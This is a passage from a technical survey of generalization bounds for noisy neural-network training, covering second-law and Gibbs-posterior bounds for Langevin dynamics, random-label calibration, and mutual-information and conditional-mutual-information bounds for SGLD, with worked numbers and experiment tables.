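- The regularization matches the initialization. The weight decay must correspond to the Gaussian that supplied the initial weights. Alternatively, training can start from a uniform distribution on a box and reflect the weights back at its walls.
- The noise has the same strength in every direction, and the temperature stays constant.
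- The bound covers the average over runs. Harel and colleagues also give a version for the weights from a single run, but it replaces the average initial loss with the largest possible one. If the loss can reach 4, the limit at $\beta = n/10$ rises from 0.19 to 0.45.

A mismatch between regularization and initialization adds the KL divergence between the two Gaussians. For 471,000 weights, a prior variance that is 10% too large adds 1,040 nats, which would raise the limit at $\beta = n/10$ only from 0.19 to 0.21. A prior with twice the initial standard deviation would make the bound vacuous. Only weights in mismatched layers contribute.

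Harel and colleagues describe the required weight decay as small and found that it had no significant effect over practical training times. Its coefficient is $1/(\beta\sigma^2)$. For a layer with an initial variance of 1/1,000, the coefficient is 0.017 at $\beta = 60{,}000$ and 0.17 at $\beta = 6{,}000$. Both values are much larger than the 0.0005 common in image classifiers.

The average bound holds at all times simultaneously because the PAC-Bayes theorem covers every posterior, so a user could choose the stopping time after examining the training set. The bound does not cover stopping a single run when its loss is low, because the weights selected this way no longer have the distribution $Q_t$.

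Harel and colleagues construct a process that starts and ends with no dependence on the training set but overfits in between, so it is not enough for the initial and stationary distributions to both be close to some distribution chosen without the data. Their theorem excludes this process by also limiting the divergence in the opposite direction, from the prior to the stationary distribution. The Gibbs posterior meets this requirement when the average initial loss is finite, because it gives some weight to every region that the prior covers.

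### What the noise costs in accuracy

A small generalization gap is useful only if the network can still learn. Harel and colleagues calculated that in linear regression with $d$ weights, the thermal noise adds about $d/(2\beta)$ to the training loss. This increase is small when $\beta$ is much larger than $d$, but a small generalization gap requires $\beta$ to be much smaller than the number of training examples $n$, so both are possible only when there are far fewer weights than examples.

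Neural networks can do better than linear regression because their loss is nearly flat in most directions, and noise along a flat direction adds almost nothing to the loss. In linear regression, noise adds $1/(2\beta)$ to the loss for each curved direction. If all 471,000 directions of a network were steep, the noise at $\beta = 6{,}000$ would add 39 to the loss and make learning impossible.

To test this, Harel and colleagues used SGLD to train networks on two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Their MNIST network had four hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 128 units, and they trained it for 60 passes through the data with a step size of 0.01. In the table, the "simple bound" is the training error plus the limit on the gap. The last column gives a tighter bound, computed from the same limit on the KL divergence by inverting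 the binary KL divergence exactly.

| β/n | Training error | Test error | Limit on the gap | Simple bound | Bound by exact inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 21.2% | 18.3% |
| 0.15 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 21.5% |
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 38.1% | 40.9% | 32.9% |
| 0.7 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 50.4% | 52.5% | 45.3% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 60.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.6% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 78.1% |
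| No noise | 0.01% | 2.3% | above 100% | vacuous | vacuous |

The networks learn at temperatures where the bound is nonvacuous, but the bound and the test error are lowest at opposite ends of the range. At $\beta = 0.03n$, where the bound is lowest, the test error is five times that of training without noise. PAC-Bayes-SGD did better on a similar two-class task, with a bound of 16.1% for a stochastic network whose test error was 3.4%.

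The actual gap never exceeds 2.3 percentage points, so the bound greatly overstates it at every temperature in the table. On SVHN, a convolutional network at $\beta = 0.01n$ had a simple bound of about 13% and a test error of 10.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, the lowest simple bound was 21.7%, and the test error was 10.9%.

These runs used finite steps and minibatches, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The bounds in the table would hold for the continuous process at the same temperature and training error.

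Harel and colleagues also tried a synthetic task in which the label is the parity of three hidden positions in a string of 70 bits. The network overfitted when $\beta$ was at least $n^2$ and generalized better with $\beta$ between $1.5n$ and $12n$. So the temperature still affects generalization above $\beta = n$, where the second-law bound is vacuous.

### The KL divergence as an area

Maurer and colleagues obtain a bound that depends on the data and can remain useful when $\beta$ exceeds $n$. They measure how the average training loss falls as they lower the temperature.

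Let $b$ be an inverse temperature between 0 and $\beta$. Differentiating the logarithm of the normalizing constant gives

$$\frac{d}{db}\big(-\ln Z_b\big) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[\hat R(w)\,e^{-b\hat R(w)}\big]}{Z_b} = \hat R(G_b).$$

The derivative is the average training loss of the Gibbs posterior at $b$. At $b = 0$ the Gibbs posterior is the prior and $\ln Z_0 = 0$, so integrating up to $\beta$ yields

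$$-\ln Z_\beta = \int_0^\beta \hat R(G_b)\,db.$$

Substituting this into $\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\|P) = -\beta\hat R(G_\beta) - \ln Z_\beta$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\,\|\,P) = \int_0^\beta\big[\hat R(G_b) - \hat R(G_\beta)\big]\,db.$$

On a plot of average training loss against inverse temperature, the KL divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the training loss under $G_b$. Physicists have long known this identity for the KL divergence, but researchers had made little use of it to study generalization. Maurer and colleagues learned only after submitting their paper that Ujváry and colleagues had used parts of the identity in 2023.

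In the same plot, the second-law limit $\beta\hat R(P)$ is the area of the whole rectangle below the curve's initial height. This limit can be much larger than the KL divergence. In the three-candidate example from the first section, at $\beta = 100$, the KL divergence is 1.06 nats, while the second-law limit is 16.6 nats even after subtracting the final loss.

The area can differ between true and random labels even when the final training loss is zero for both. With true labels, many weight vectors classify most examples correctly, so the loss falls while the temperature is still high. Random labels have no common pattern, so the loss falls only when the temperature is low enough for the network to fit examples individually.

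Suppose that $n = 8{,}000$, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and we know the average loss at eight temperatures. We then draw a network at $\beta = 64{,}000$, and its training loss is zero. For a single draw, the bound uses $\ln(g_\beta(w)/p(w))$ in place of the KL divergence. Because the network has zero training loss, this log ratio equals the whole area under the curve. The losses below are invented, and each row gives the loss at the start of an interval times the interval's width.

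| Interval of β | Loss, true labels | Area (nats) | Loss, random labels | Area (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 0.50 | 250 | 0.50 | 250 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 0.15 | 75 | 0.49 | 245 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.08 | 80 | 0.48 | 480 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.04 | 80 | 0.46 | 920 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.02 | 80 | 0.42 | 1,680 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.34 | 2,720 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 0.005 | 80 | 0.20 | 3,200 |
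| 32,000 to 64,000 | 0.0025 | 80 | 0.08 | 2,560 |
| Total | | 805 | | 12,055 |

Since the curve never rises, these sums can only overestimate the area. With $\delta = 0.01$, the confidence term $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ is 9.8 nats. At zero training loss the exact inversion is $1 - e^{-c}$, so the bound for true labels is

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{805 + 9.8}{8000}\right) \approx 0.097.$$

For random labels the bound is 0.78, which is correctly above 0.5. Maurer and colleagues also give the simpler formula $2(A + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta))/n$, where $A$ is the area. It gives 0.20 for the true labels. The second-law rectangle has an area of 32,000 nats for both true and random labels, and its bound on the average error exceeds 0.98.

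Here $\beta$ is eight times $n$. Doubling $\beta$ again would double the rectangle, but if the loss on true labels halved again, the area would grow by only 80 nats and the bound would rise to 0.106.

Maurer and colleagues also combine the area with the second-law argument, for a process that starts from the prior but has not fully converged. Let $\lambda_t = \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|G_\beta)/\mathrm{KL}(P\|G_\beta)$ be the fraction of the initial divergence that remains at time $t$. Then

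$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P) \le \lambda_t\,\beta\hat R(P) + (1-\lambda_t)\int_0^\beta\hat R(G_b)\,db.$$

In the example with true labels, the limit is 1,117 nats if 1% of the initial divergence remains and 3,925 nats if 10% remains. If the average training loss were zero, these limits would give error bounds of 13% and 39%. The process therefore has to get very close to the Gibbs posterior to benefit fully from the smaller area. No practical method can measure $\lambda_t$ for a large network.

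### Calibration on random labels

Computing the area requires the average loss under the Gibbs posterior at every temperature, but SGLD only approximates these losses. If its approximations are too high, the estimated area is too large, which is a conservative error. Overestimates are plausible for runs that start from the prior, because their losses fall during training. However, the distribution of the final weights also diverges from the Gibbs posterior by an unknown amount, and leaving this divergence out makes the bound too low.

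A rigorous version would add proven bounds on these errors, but the available bounds are far too large. For Langevin training with full gradients, the discretization error in KL divergence is roughly $8\eta d\beta H^2/\alpha$, where $H$ bounds the curvature of the loss and the constant $\alpha$ determines how quickly the continuous process converges. Even distinguishing one temperature from half that temperature requires $8\eta d H^2/\alpha$ to be smaller than the average training loss.

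Maurer and colleagues' smallest network had 392,500 weights. Even if $H$ and $\alpha$ were both 1, its step size would have to be about $3\times10^{-7}$. The step sizes they used, 0.01 for MNIST and 0.005 or 0.01 for CIFAR-10, are tens of thousands of times larger.

They therefore replaced the missing error terms with a calibration on random labels.

1. Train at a series of temperatures on the true labels and compute the area $A$.
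2. Randomize the training labels, repeat the runs with the same settings, and compute the area $\bar A$.
3. Find the smallest factor $r$ for which $r\bar A$ gives an error bound of at least 0.5, the true error rate, at every temperature.
4. Use $rA$ as the KL divergence in the bound for the true labels.

The procedure needs no test data, but its bounds are heuristic because it assumes that $A$ and $\bar A$ differ from the corresponding KL divergences by the same factor. Maurer and colleagues sketch an argument for this at very low temperatures in Bayesian linear regression, but have no proof for neural networks.

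Calibration also assumes that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight on random labels. The theorem implies only that the KL divergence is at least large enough to allow an error of 0.5. Step 3 picks the smallest factor that satisfies this, so if the bound is loose, the true divergence may be larger than $r\bar A$, and the bound on true labels could then be too low. Step 3 also forces the calibrated bound to stay above 0.5 on random labels, so the fact that it does is not independent evidence for the calibration.

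### Experiments beyond β = n

The main experiments used 8,000 training examples and nine values of $\beta$ from 0 to 64,000. The MNIST task was again to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the CIFAR-10 task was to separate animals from vehicles. The prior had a standard deviation of 5. Since Maurer and colleagues knew of no sufficient test for convergence, they stopped each run when a slow running average of its loss stopped falling.

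On MNIST, the training error of the two-layer network with true labels fell from 50% at $\beta = 0$ to 17% at 500 and 10% at 1,000. It fell more slowly on CIFAR-10, where the network also overfitted more. With random labels, the training error reached about 10% or less at $\beta = 64{,}000$, so the networks could fit most labels even when the labels had no pattern.

| Task and network | Test error at β = 64,000 | Calibrated bound | Calibration factor r | Test error of plain SGD |
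|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 1,000 | 5.0% | 8.6% | 0.77 | 3.6% |
| MNIST, three layers of 500 | 5.5% | 13.1% | 0.26 | 3.6% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.08 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two layers of 1,500 | 17.2% | 22.7% | 0.89 | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10, three layers of 1,000 | 17.8% | 28.1% | 0.24 | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.0% | 20.3% | 0.18 | 9.3% |

All six bounds are above the test error, and some are close to it. But every calibration factor is below 1, so calibration lowers the bounds. The effect is largest for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Without its factor of 0.08, its bound would have been about 37%, assuming its training error was near zero.

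Across ten random seeds, the factor was 0.75 ± 0.02 for the two-layer MNIST network and 0.84 ± 0.02 for the CIFAR-10 network. The small spread rules out an accident of initialization, but it does not show that the factor is correct.

Within each task, the high-temperature bounds at $\beta = 1{,}000$ also ranked the three architectures in the same order as their test errors at $\beta = 64{,}000$. This supports the idea that the early part of the curve contains information about generalization, whether or not the calibrated bounds are valid.

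On the full ten-class MNIST data, the calibrated bound was 0.247 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.034, and 0.203 for a convolutional network with a test error of 0.018. Both bounds are lower than the best certificates, 0.316 and 0.217, that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained with the same architectures and a prior chosen without data. However, the calibrated bounds depend on the calibration assumptions, while those certificates follow from a theorem.

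### Finite steps, uneven noise and plain SGD

The second-law inequality itself holds in discrete time as well. It applies to any random process with a fixed transition rule and a stationary distribution, including SGLD with a constant step size and independently drawn minibatches, but the stationary distribution is hard to find. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) describes it as a perturbed Gibbs distribution and calculates it exactly for a quadratic loss. For neural networks, Harel and colleagues expect the error terms from such approximations to depend on dimension or smoothness and to make a nonvacuous bound difficult to obtain.

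For the Metropolis-adjusted algorithm from the first section, the second-law bound holds with finite steps and without assuming convergence, as long as the initial weights are drawn from the prior. However, the standard acceptance rule requires computing the loss on the whole training set for every proposed step.

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) note in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that the Gibbs posterior remains stationary under uneven noise if the same fixed matrix scales both the noise covariance and the gradient, including the weight-decay term. Minibatch noise doesn't meet this condition, because it changes with the weights and SGD doesn't rescale its gradient to match.

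The main result of Tsipory and colleagues concerns whether noisy training reaches a low loss. They extend the second-law argument to show that events sufficiently rare at initialization remain rare throughout training. For wide networks with smooth activations and squared loss, they prove that the expected training loss falls exponentially to a floor. The rate does not depend on the temperature, and the weights need not stay near their initial values.

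This guarantee does not combine well with the bound on the gap. The floor includes a term of order $n/(\beta\lambda_1)$, where $\lambda_1$ depends on how distinct the inputs are and is at most a constant. A low floor therefore requires $\beta$ to be much larger than $n$, but the second-law bound is vacuous for such $\beta$. The theorem also requires a width of at least order $\beta n$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 3.6 billion units per layer when $\beta = n = 60{,}000$.

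None of these results covers plain SGD, which has no thermal noise and so no finite $\beta$ to insert. Maurer and colleagues found that SGD's test error was below the calibrated bound for SGLD at $\beta = 64{,}000$ in all six of their comparisons. They hypothesize that bounds at very low temperatures may transfer to SGD, but say this needs more testing. Harel and colleagues point out a more basic obstacle. Minibatch noise may act in only some directions and concentrate the weights on a lower-dimensional surface, which would make the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior infinite.

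## How injected noise limits what the weights retain

The second-law argument limits how far Langevin training can move the weights from their initial distribution. A related approach limits how much information the trained weights contain about the training set. A network that retains little information about its particular examples cannot overfit them much, and injected noise puts a calculable limit on how much of this information each training step can add.

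### Mutual information and the generalization gap

Let $Q_S$ be the distribution of weights that an algorithm produces from the training set $S$, and let $\bar Q$ be the average of $Q_S$ over all the training sets that the data source could have supplied. The mutual information between the training set and the weights is

$$I(S;W) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\,\|\,\bar Q)\big].$$

The information that the weights retain about the training set is zero if the weights have the same distribution for every training set. If the algorithm picks one of $M$ candidates, this information is at most $\ln M$ nats.

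Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended earlier work by Russo and Zou and proved that for a loss in $[0,1]$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(W) - \hat R(W)]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}.$$

If the weights retain 1,000 nats about 50,000 examples, the expected generalization gap is at most $\sqrt{1000/100{,}000} = 0.1$.

The proof compares two joint distributions of a training set $S$ and weights. Under $Q$, the weights come from training on $S$. Under $P$, they come from training on an independent set, so $S$ is new data for them and the expected gap is zero. The mutual information $I$ is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, so we can apply the inequality $\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^f]$ from the PAC-Bayes proof with $f = \lambda(R - \hat R)$. For a loss in $[0,1]$, the logarithm is at most $\lambda^2/(8n)$,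 so the expected gap under $Q$ is at most $I/\lambda + \lambda/(8n)$. Choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{8nI}$ gives the result.

The bound applies to the expected gap over training sets and training runs, so it does not guarantee a small gap for any one network. For example, an algorithm that returns a fixed network 99% of the time and memorizes its data the rest of the time has a small expected gap, but it fails completely to generalize when it memorizes. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, use a similar example to show that bounds on average information cannot guarantee a very small failure probability.

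The version of Xu and Raginsky's bound that holds with a stated confidence divides the information by the failure probability. With 1,000 nats, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, it limits the gap to only 0.89. The failure probability enters a PAC-Bayes bound only through a logarithm, so a KL divergence of 1,000 nats limits the gap, averaged over draws of the weights, to about 0.10 at the same confidence.

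### The KL divergence as an upper estimate

Nobody can compute $I(S;W)$ from a single training set, since $\bar Q$ depends on the unknown data source. The KL divergence from a fixed prior is an upper estimate of it. For any prior $P$ chosen without the data,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\,\|\,P)\big] = I(S;W) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\,\|\,P).$$

To prove this, write the log ratio of the densities as

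$$\ln\frac{q_S(w)}{p(w)} = \ln\frac{q_S(w)}{\bar q(w)} + \ln\frac{\bar q(w)}{p(w)}$$

and average over $w \sim Q_S$ and then over $S$. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information. The second depends on $S$ only through $w$, and the weights have distribution $\bar Q$ once we average over training sets, so it becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\|P)$.

The last term is the mismatch between the prior and the average posterior. It is never negative, so the average KL divergence is at least the information the weights retain. The best data-independent prior is $\bar Q$ itself, which removes the mismatch.

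Xu and Raginsky use this relation to derive the Gibbs posterior. They look for an algorithm that keeps $\mathbb{E}[\hat R(W)] + I(S;W)/\beta$ low, so that it fits the data while retaining little information about them. Since $I(S;W)$ is unknown, they replace it with the expected KL divergence from a fixed prior. The Gibbs posterior minimizes the resulting objective.

The same identity applies to the KL term in Hinton and van Camp's description length. On average, sending the noisy weights takes at least as many bits as the mutual information, and any excess comes from using a prior that differs from the average posterior.

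### How much information random labels require

Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network had a KL divergence of 5,144 nats when trained on true labels, or 0.094 nats per training image. When trained on random labels, it had 201,131 nats, or 3.7 per image, which is far more than the task requires. A random binary label contains $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and a network that still gets 11.2% of the labels wrong needs to store only about 0.34 nats per image, or 18,800 in total. The weights trained on random labels could have retained anywhere between 18,800 and 201,131 nats of information.

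In 2017, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto studied this quantity under the name "information in the weights". They added it as a penalty to the cross-entropy loss and predicted a sharp transition between fitting and not fitting random labels. Memorizing a random label from ten classes lowers the cross-entropy by at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats and requires at least 2.3 nats in the weights. The transition should therefore occur when the penalty per nat of information reaches one nat of summed loss, because above that level memorizing a label raises the total objective. With true labels, a single learned pattern can lower the loss on many examples, so learning still lowers the objective at a higher penalty. Their experiments confirmed the predicted transition.

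In the notation of the Gibbs posterior, the threshold is $\beta = n$. Fitting all the random labels lowers the average loss by at most $\ln 10$ but adds a penalty of at least $n\ln 10/\beta$, so it can lower the objective only if $\beta > n$.

The temperature curves of Maurer and colleagues provide a recent indirect measurement of retained information. The area under such a curve estimates the KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior from its prior, which is an upper limit on that information. Their calibration requires the error bound on random binary labels to reach 0.5. At zero training error the bound is $1 - e^{-c}$, where $c$ is the KL divergence per example in nats if the confidence term is ignored. The bound reaches 0.5 at $c = \ln 2$, so the calibration requires exactly one bit per memorized label, or 5,545 nats for 8,000 examples.

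On true MNIST labels, the calibrated bound for the network with two layers of 1,000 units was 8.6%. If the heuristic calibration is accurate, this corresponds to at most 0.09 nats per example, less than a seventh of the amount needed to memorize random labels.

### What differential privacy implies in nats

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the output distribution. It is the strictest of these restrictions because it must hold for every possible training set. Steinke and Zakynthinou cite a result that an ε-differentially private algorithm retains at most $\varepsilon^2 n/2$ nats of information.

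Entropy-SGLD on MNIST had $\varepsilon = 0.0327$ and $n = 60{,}000$. If its outer weights really came from the private distribution, they would retain at most 32 nats, or 46 bits, about all 60,000 images, and the expected generalization gap would be at most 1.6 percentage points. Entropy-SGD with thermal noise of 0.01 would have $\varepsilon \approx 2.7$ even with the extra outer noise, and the limit on retained information would exceed 200,000 nats. This is about five times the information in all 60,000 binary labels, so privacy gave no useful bound at that temperature.

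For a loss in $[0,1]$, an exact sample from the Gibbs posterior is private with $\varepsilon = 2\beta/n$. It therefore retains at most $2\beta^2/n$ nats, and its expected gap is at most $\beta/n$. Xu and Raginsky cite a direct argument that halves this last bound to $\beta/(2n)$, which is 0.05 at $\beta = n/10$. A training run must reach the Gibbs posterior for this result to apply, whereas per-step accounting doesn't require that.

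### One noisy step as a communication channel

*Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2018) treats each training step as a transmission over a noisy channel. The message is the gradient, which depends on the data, and the noise is the Gaussian vector that SGLD adds.

Suppose an observer already knows the current weights. The next weights then reveal the gradient step, of length at most $\eta G$ if no minibatch gradient is longer than $G$, plus noise with variance $2\eta/\beta$ in each of the $d$ weights. Weight decay reveals nothing, because it depends only on the current weights. The standard formula for the capacity of a Gaussian channel limits the information from one step to

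$$\frac d2\ln\left(1 + \frac{\eta^2G^2}{d\cdot 2\eta/\beta}\right) = \frac d2\ln\left(1+\frac{\eta\beta G^2}{2d}\right) \le \frac{\eta\beta G^2}{4}\ \text{nats}.$$

The last step uses $\ln(1+x) \le x$ and removes the number of weights from the bound.

By the chain rule of mutual information, the information in the whole sequence of weights is at most the sum over steps. The final weights are part of that sequence, so they can't reveal more than the whole. After $T$ steps with step sizes $\eta_t$,

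$$I(S;W_T) \le \frac{\beta G^2}{4}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t, \qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[R(W_T)-\hat R(W_T)]\big| \le G\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{8n}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t}.$$

For $\eta = 0.01$, $\beta = 6{,}000$ and $G = 1$, each step adds at most 15 nats. With 60,000 examples, the limit on the gap reaches 0.5 after 2,000 steps, or a little over three passes through the data in batches of 100. If the initial loss is 0.693, the second-law argument limits the KL divergence to about 4,160 nats however long training runs. The per-step sum exceeds this after about 280 steps.

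The sum keeps growing because it also counts information that later noise erases. It accounts for what someone could learn from seeing every intermediate weight vector, but the user of a network usually sees only the last one. The benefit is that the bound also covers any average or other function of the intermediate weights. The order of the examples can follow any rule that does not depend on the weights.

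Pensia and colleagues show that with step sizes proportional to $1/t$, the bound on the generalization gap grows only like $\sqrt{\ln T}$. But their example sets the noise variance equal to the step size, which corresponds to $\beta = 2$. At such a high temperature, the Gibbs posterior barely differs from the prior, so a network would learn almost nothing. At a realistic $\beta$, the same formula gives a much larger bound.

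### Replacing the worst-case gradient

The constant $G$ has to hold for every possible weight vector and example, so for a deep network it may be enormous or infinite unless the algorithm clips its gradients. Much of the later work, which the thesis *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) reviews, replaces $G$ with a smaller quantity.

*Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2017) had already given two alternatives. One uses stability, which is how much the result of training changes when a single example is replaced. Without noise, replacing one example can send the weights into a different valley of the loss. With Gaussian noise, the weights reach each valley with some probability, and that probability changes only slightly with the data. The resulting bound is of order $(G/n)\sqrt{\beta\sum_t\eta_t}$, so it falls as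 $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

The faster rate applies only when $\eta_t\beta G^2$ is below 1, which means each step reveals less than a quarter of a nat. In the example above, $\eta_t\beta G^2$ is 60, so the bound is useless. A step size of 0.0001 meets the condition, but reaching the same total of step sizes then takes 200,000 steps instead of 2,000. The bound on the gap would be about 0.006, ignoring constant factors.

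Mou and colleagues' other bound uses PAC-Bayes theory and the gradients that actually occur during training. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, it is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac\beta n\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t\,e^{-\lambda(\eta_{t+1}+\dots+\eta_T)/2}\;\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2},$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at step $t$, without the weight decay. The exponential factor discounts early steps, so the sum need not grow forever. How fast it discounts them depends on the weight decay. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.17$, the value that matched a typical initialization at $\beta = 6{,}000$, a step's contribution shrinks by a factor of $e$ after about 1,200 further steps. At the more common $\lambda = 0.0005$, this takes 400,000 steps.

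Squared gradient norms are still a poor measure of retained information, because most of a gradient is predictable. If all examples push the weights in the same direction, that direction reveals little about which examples were in the training set. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) makes some progress on this by measuring the information about one example at a time. For SGLD, this improves the bound of Pensia and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$, or about 3.3 for 60,000 examples, but the new bound still relies on $G$.

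Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, removed the predictable part. They leave out one randomly chosen example and build a prior from the other $n-1$ and the order of the minibatches. At each step the prior predicts the gradient by replacing the missing example's contribution with the average over the others. Only the error of this prediction, $\xi_t$, counts towards the bound, so the step costs

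$$\frac{\eta_t\beta\|\xi_t\|^2}{4}\ \text{nats}.$$

If the missing example is not in the minibatch, the prediction is exact and the step costs nothing. With batches of 100 from 60,000 examples, this happens in all but one step in 600. (The paper prints half the value above, which makes its bound too small by a factor of 1.4.)

In experiments on image data, the squared prediction errors were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norms. Since the bound contains a square root, this tightens it by a factor of about 10 to 100. The bounds stayed nonvacuous for many more passes through the data and were tightest at small learning rates and high temperatures. Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that SGLD has difficulty reaching a very low training error under those conditions.

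### Which examples were in the training set?

Mutual information can be infinite even for an algorithm that does not overfit, and better accounting of the steps does not fix this. A real number can contain infinitely many digits, so an algorithm that reveals one data point exactly has infinite mutual information. For example, the exact mean of $n$ Gaussian measurements is a sound estimate, but reporting it reveals infinitely many nats. The same problem affects learning a cutoff between two classes of numbers, one of the simplest classification tasks. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe a proof that, when the numbers are continuous, any learner that returns a cutoff consistent with its data has unbounded mutual information for some data sources.

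Their remedy is the conditional mutual information (CMI). To define it, we draw $n$ pairs of examples from the data source and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The CMI is the information that the trained weights give about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. Each training example can contribute at most one bit, so the CMI never exceeds $n\ln 2$ nats. An algorithm that reveals only one data point has a CMI of one bit. For some algorithms that learn a cutoff, the CMI stays constant as $n$ grows.

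For a loss in $[0,1]$, the expected gap is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$. In *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) proved that CMI is never larger than $I(S;W)$. But this CMI bound has a larger constant than Xu and Raginsky's, so it is tighter only if CMI is less than a quarter of $I(S;W)$. At zero training error, the expected risk is at most $3\,\mathrm{CMI}/n$, which is 0.06 for a CMI of 1,000 nats and 50,000 examples.

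CMI also limits how well membership attacks can identify a model's training examples. If CMI is 1,000 nats for 50,000 pairs, an attacker who sees the weights and all the pairs can guess the training example correctly in at most about 60% of pairs on average, compared with 50% by chance. At the maximum CMI of one bit per pair, the attacker can identify every training example.

Haghifam and colleagues applied the idea to Langevin training with full gradients. Their prior may depend on every training example except one, and on a pair that contains the missing one. At each step it predicts the gradient from a weighted average of the two candidates. If it gives weight $\theta_t$ to the correct candidate, the step costs

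$$\frac{\eta_t\beta}{4n^2}\,\|\zeta_t\|^2(1-\theta_t)^2\ \text{nats},$$

where $\zeta_t$ is the difference between the candidates' gradients. The earlier weights provide statistical evidence about which candidate is correct, and the prior can use it. As the evidence accumulates, $\theta_t$ approaches 1 and further steps cost almost nothing. A very different gradient is expensive at first, but it also identifies the training example sooner.

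The table compares their bound, using the best weighting rule they found, with Negrea and colleagues' bound and with Li, Luo and Qiao's bound, which uses squared gradient norms. All numbers are percentages at the end of training.

| Task and network | Training error | Measured gap | Li, Luo and Qiao | Negrea and colleagues | Haghifam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.3 | 0.9 | 600 | 68 | 39 |
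| MNIST, convolutional | 2.6 | 0.6 | 245 | 21 | 13 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 8.0 | 3.7 | 599 | 83 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 9.4 | 32.9 | 20,754 | 4,113 | 63 |

The improvement is largest on CIFAR-10, where the network overfits badly. After about 600 steps, the prior could identify the training example almost without error, and the bound stopped rising, ending at about twice the measured gap. On MNIST, the two candidates were hard to distinguish because the network behaves almost the same on training and new examples, so the bound kept growing by small amounts and ended at 24 to 44 times the gap.

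These are estimates of bounds on the average gap, so they are not directly comparable with certificates. Still, adding the training error to the estimate for the fully connected MNIST network gives 43%, above the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified for a similar architecture with a prior chosen without data.

### Counting what later noise erases

The hypothesis test stops the bound from growing once the training example is obvious. Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, instead account for the information that later noise erases. They compare two SGLD runs on independent training sets $S$ and $S'$ by tracking the KL divergence between the distributions of their current weights. This divergence, averaged over the training sets, is an upper bound on $I(S;W_t)$.

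At each step, the different gradients push the distributions apart, increasing this divergence by an amount proportional to $\eta$. The noise brings them together, multiplying the divergence by $e^{-\eta/(4\beta c)}$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on how quickly the Langevin process converges. The divergence rises until the two effects balance. The resulting bound on the gap is of order $\sqrt{\min(\eta T, 1)/n}$, which stops growing with $T$ and does not require shrinking step sizes. Unlike an earlier time-independent bound by Farghly and Rebeschini, it does not become vacuous as the step size goes to zero.

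The theorem assumes, as Raginsky and colleagues did, that the gradient changes at a bounded rate and that gradient descent pulls very large weights back towards the origin. The theorem's main weakness is the constant $c$, which comes from their analysis and can grow exponentially with $\beta$ and the number of weights, so the bound may level off far above 1. The second-law bound does not need this constant but has its own conditions.

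### SGD without added noise

All the per-step limits are proportional to $\beta$ and become infinite when the injected noise goes to zero. This reflects how SGD behaves without that noise, not just a weakness of the proofs. With a fixed initialization and order of minibatches, SGD is a deterministic function of its training set, so if the inputs are continuous, the exact weights can contain infinite information about them. On a real computer the information is finite but too large to give a useful limit. Storing 471,000 weights at 32 bits each allows up to 10.4 million nats, which for 55,000 examples limits the generalization gap only to about 9.7.

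Neu and colleagues analyse unmodified SGD in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) by adding "virtual" Gaussian noise to the weights only in the proof. The proof defines a second path that receives the same gradients, computed at the real weights, but also accumulates noise. Its final weights contain finite information about the training data, so the usual bound applies to them. A further term covers the difference in loss between these perturbed weights and the real final weights.

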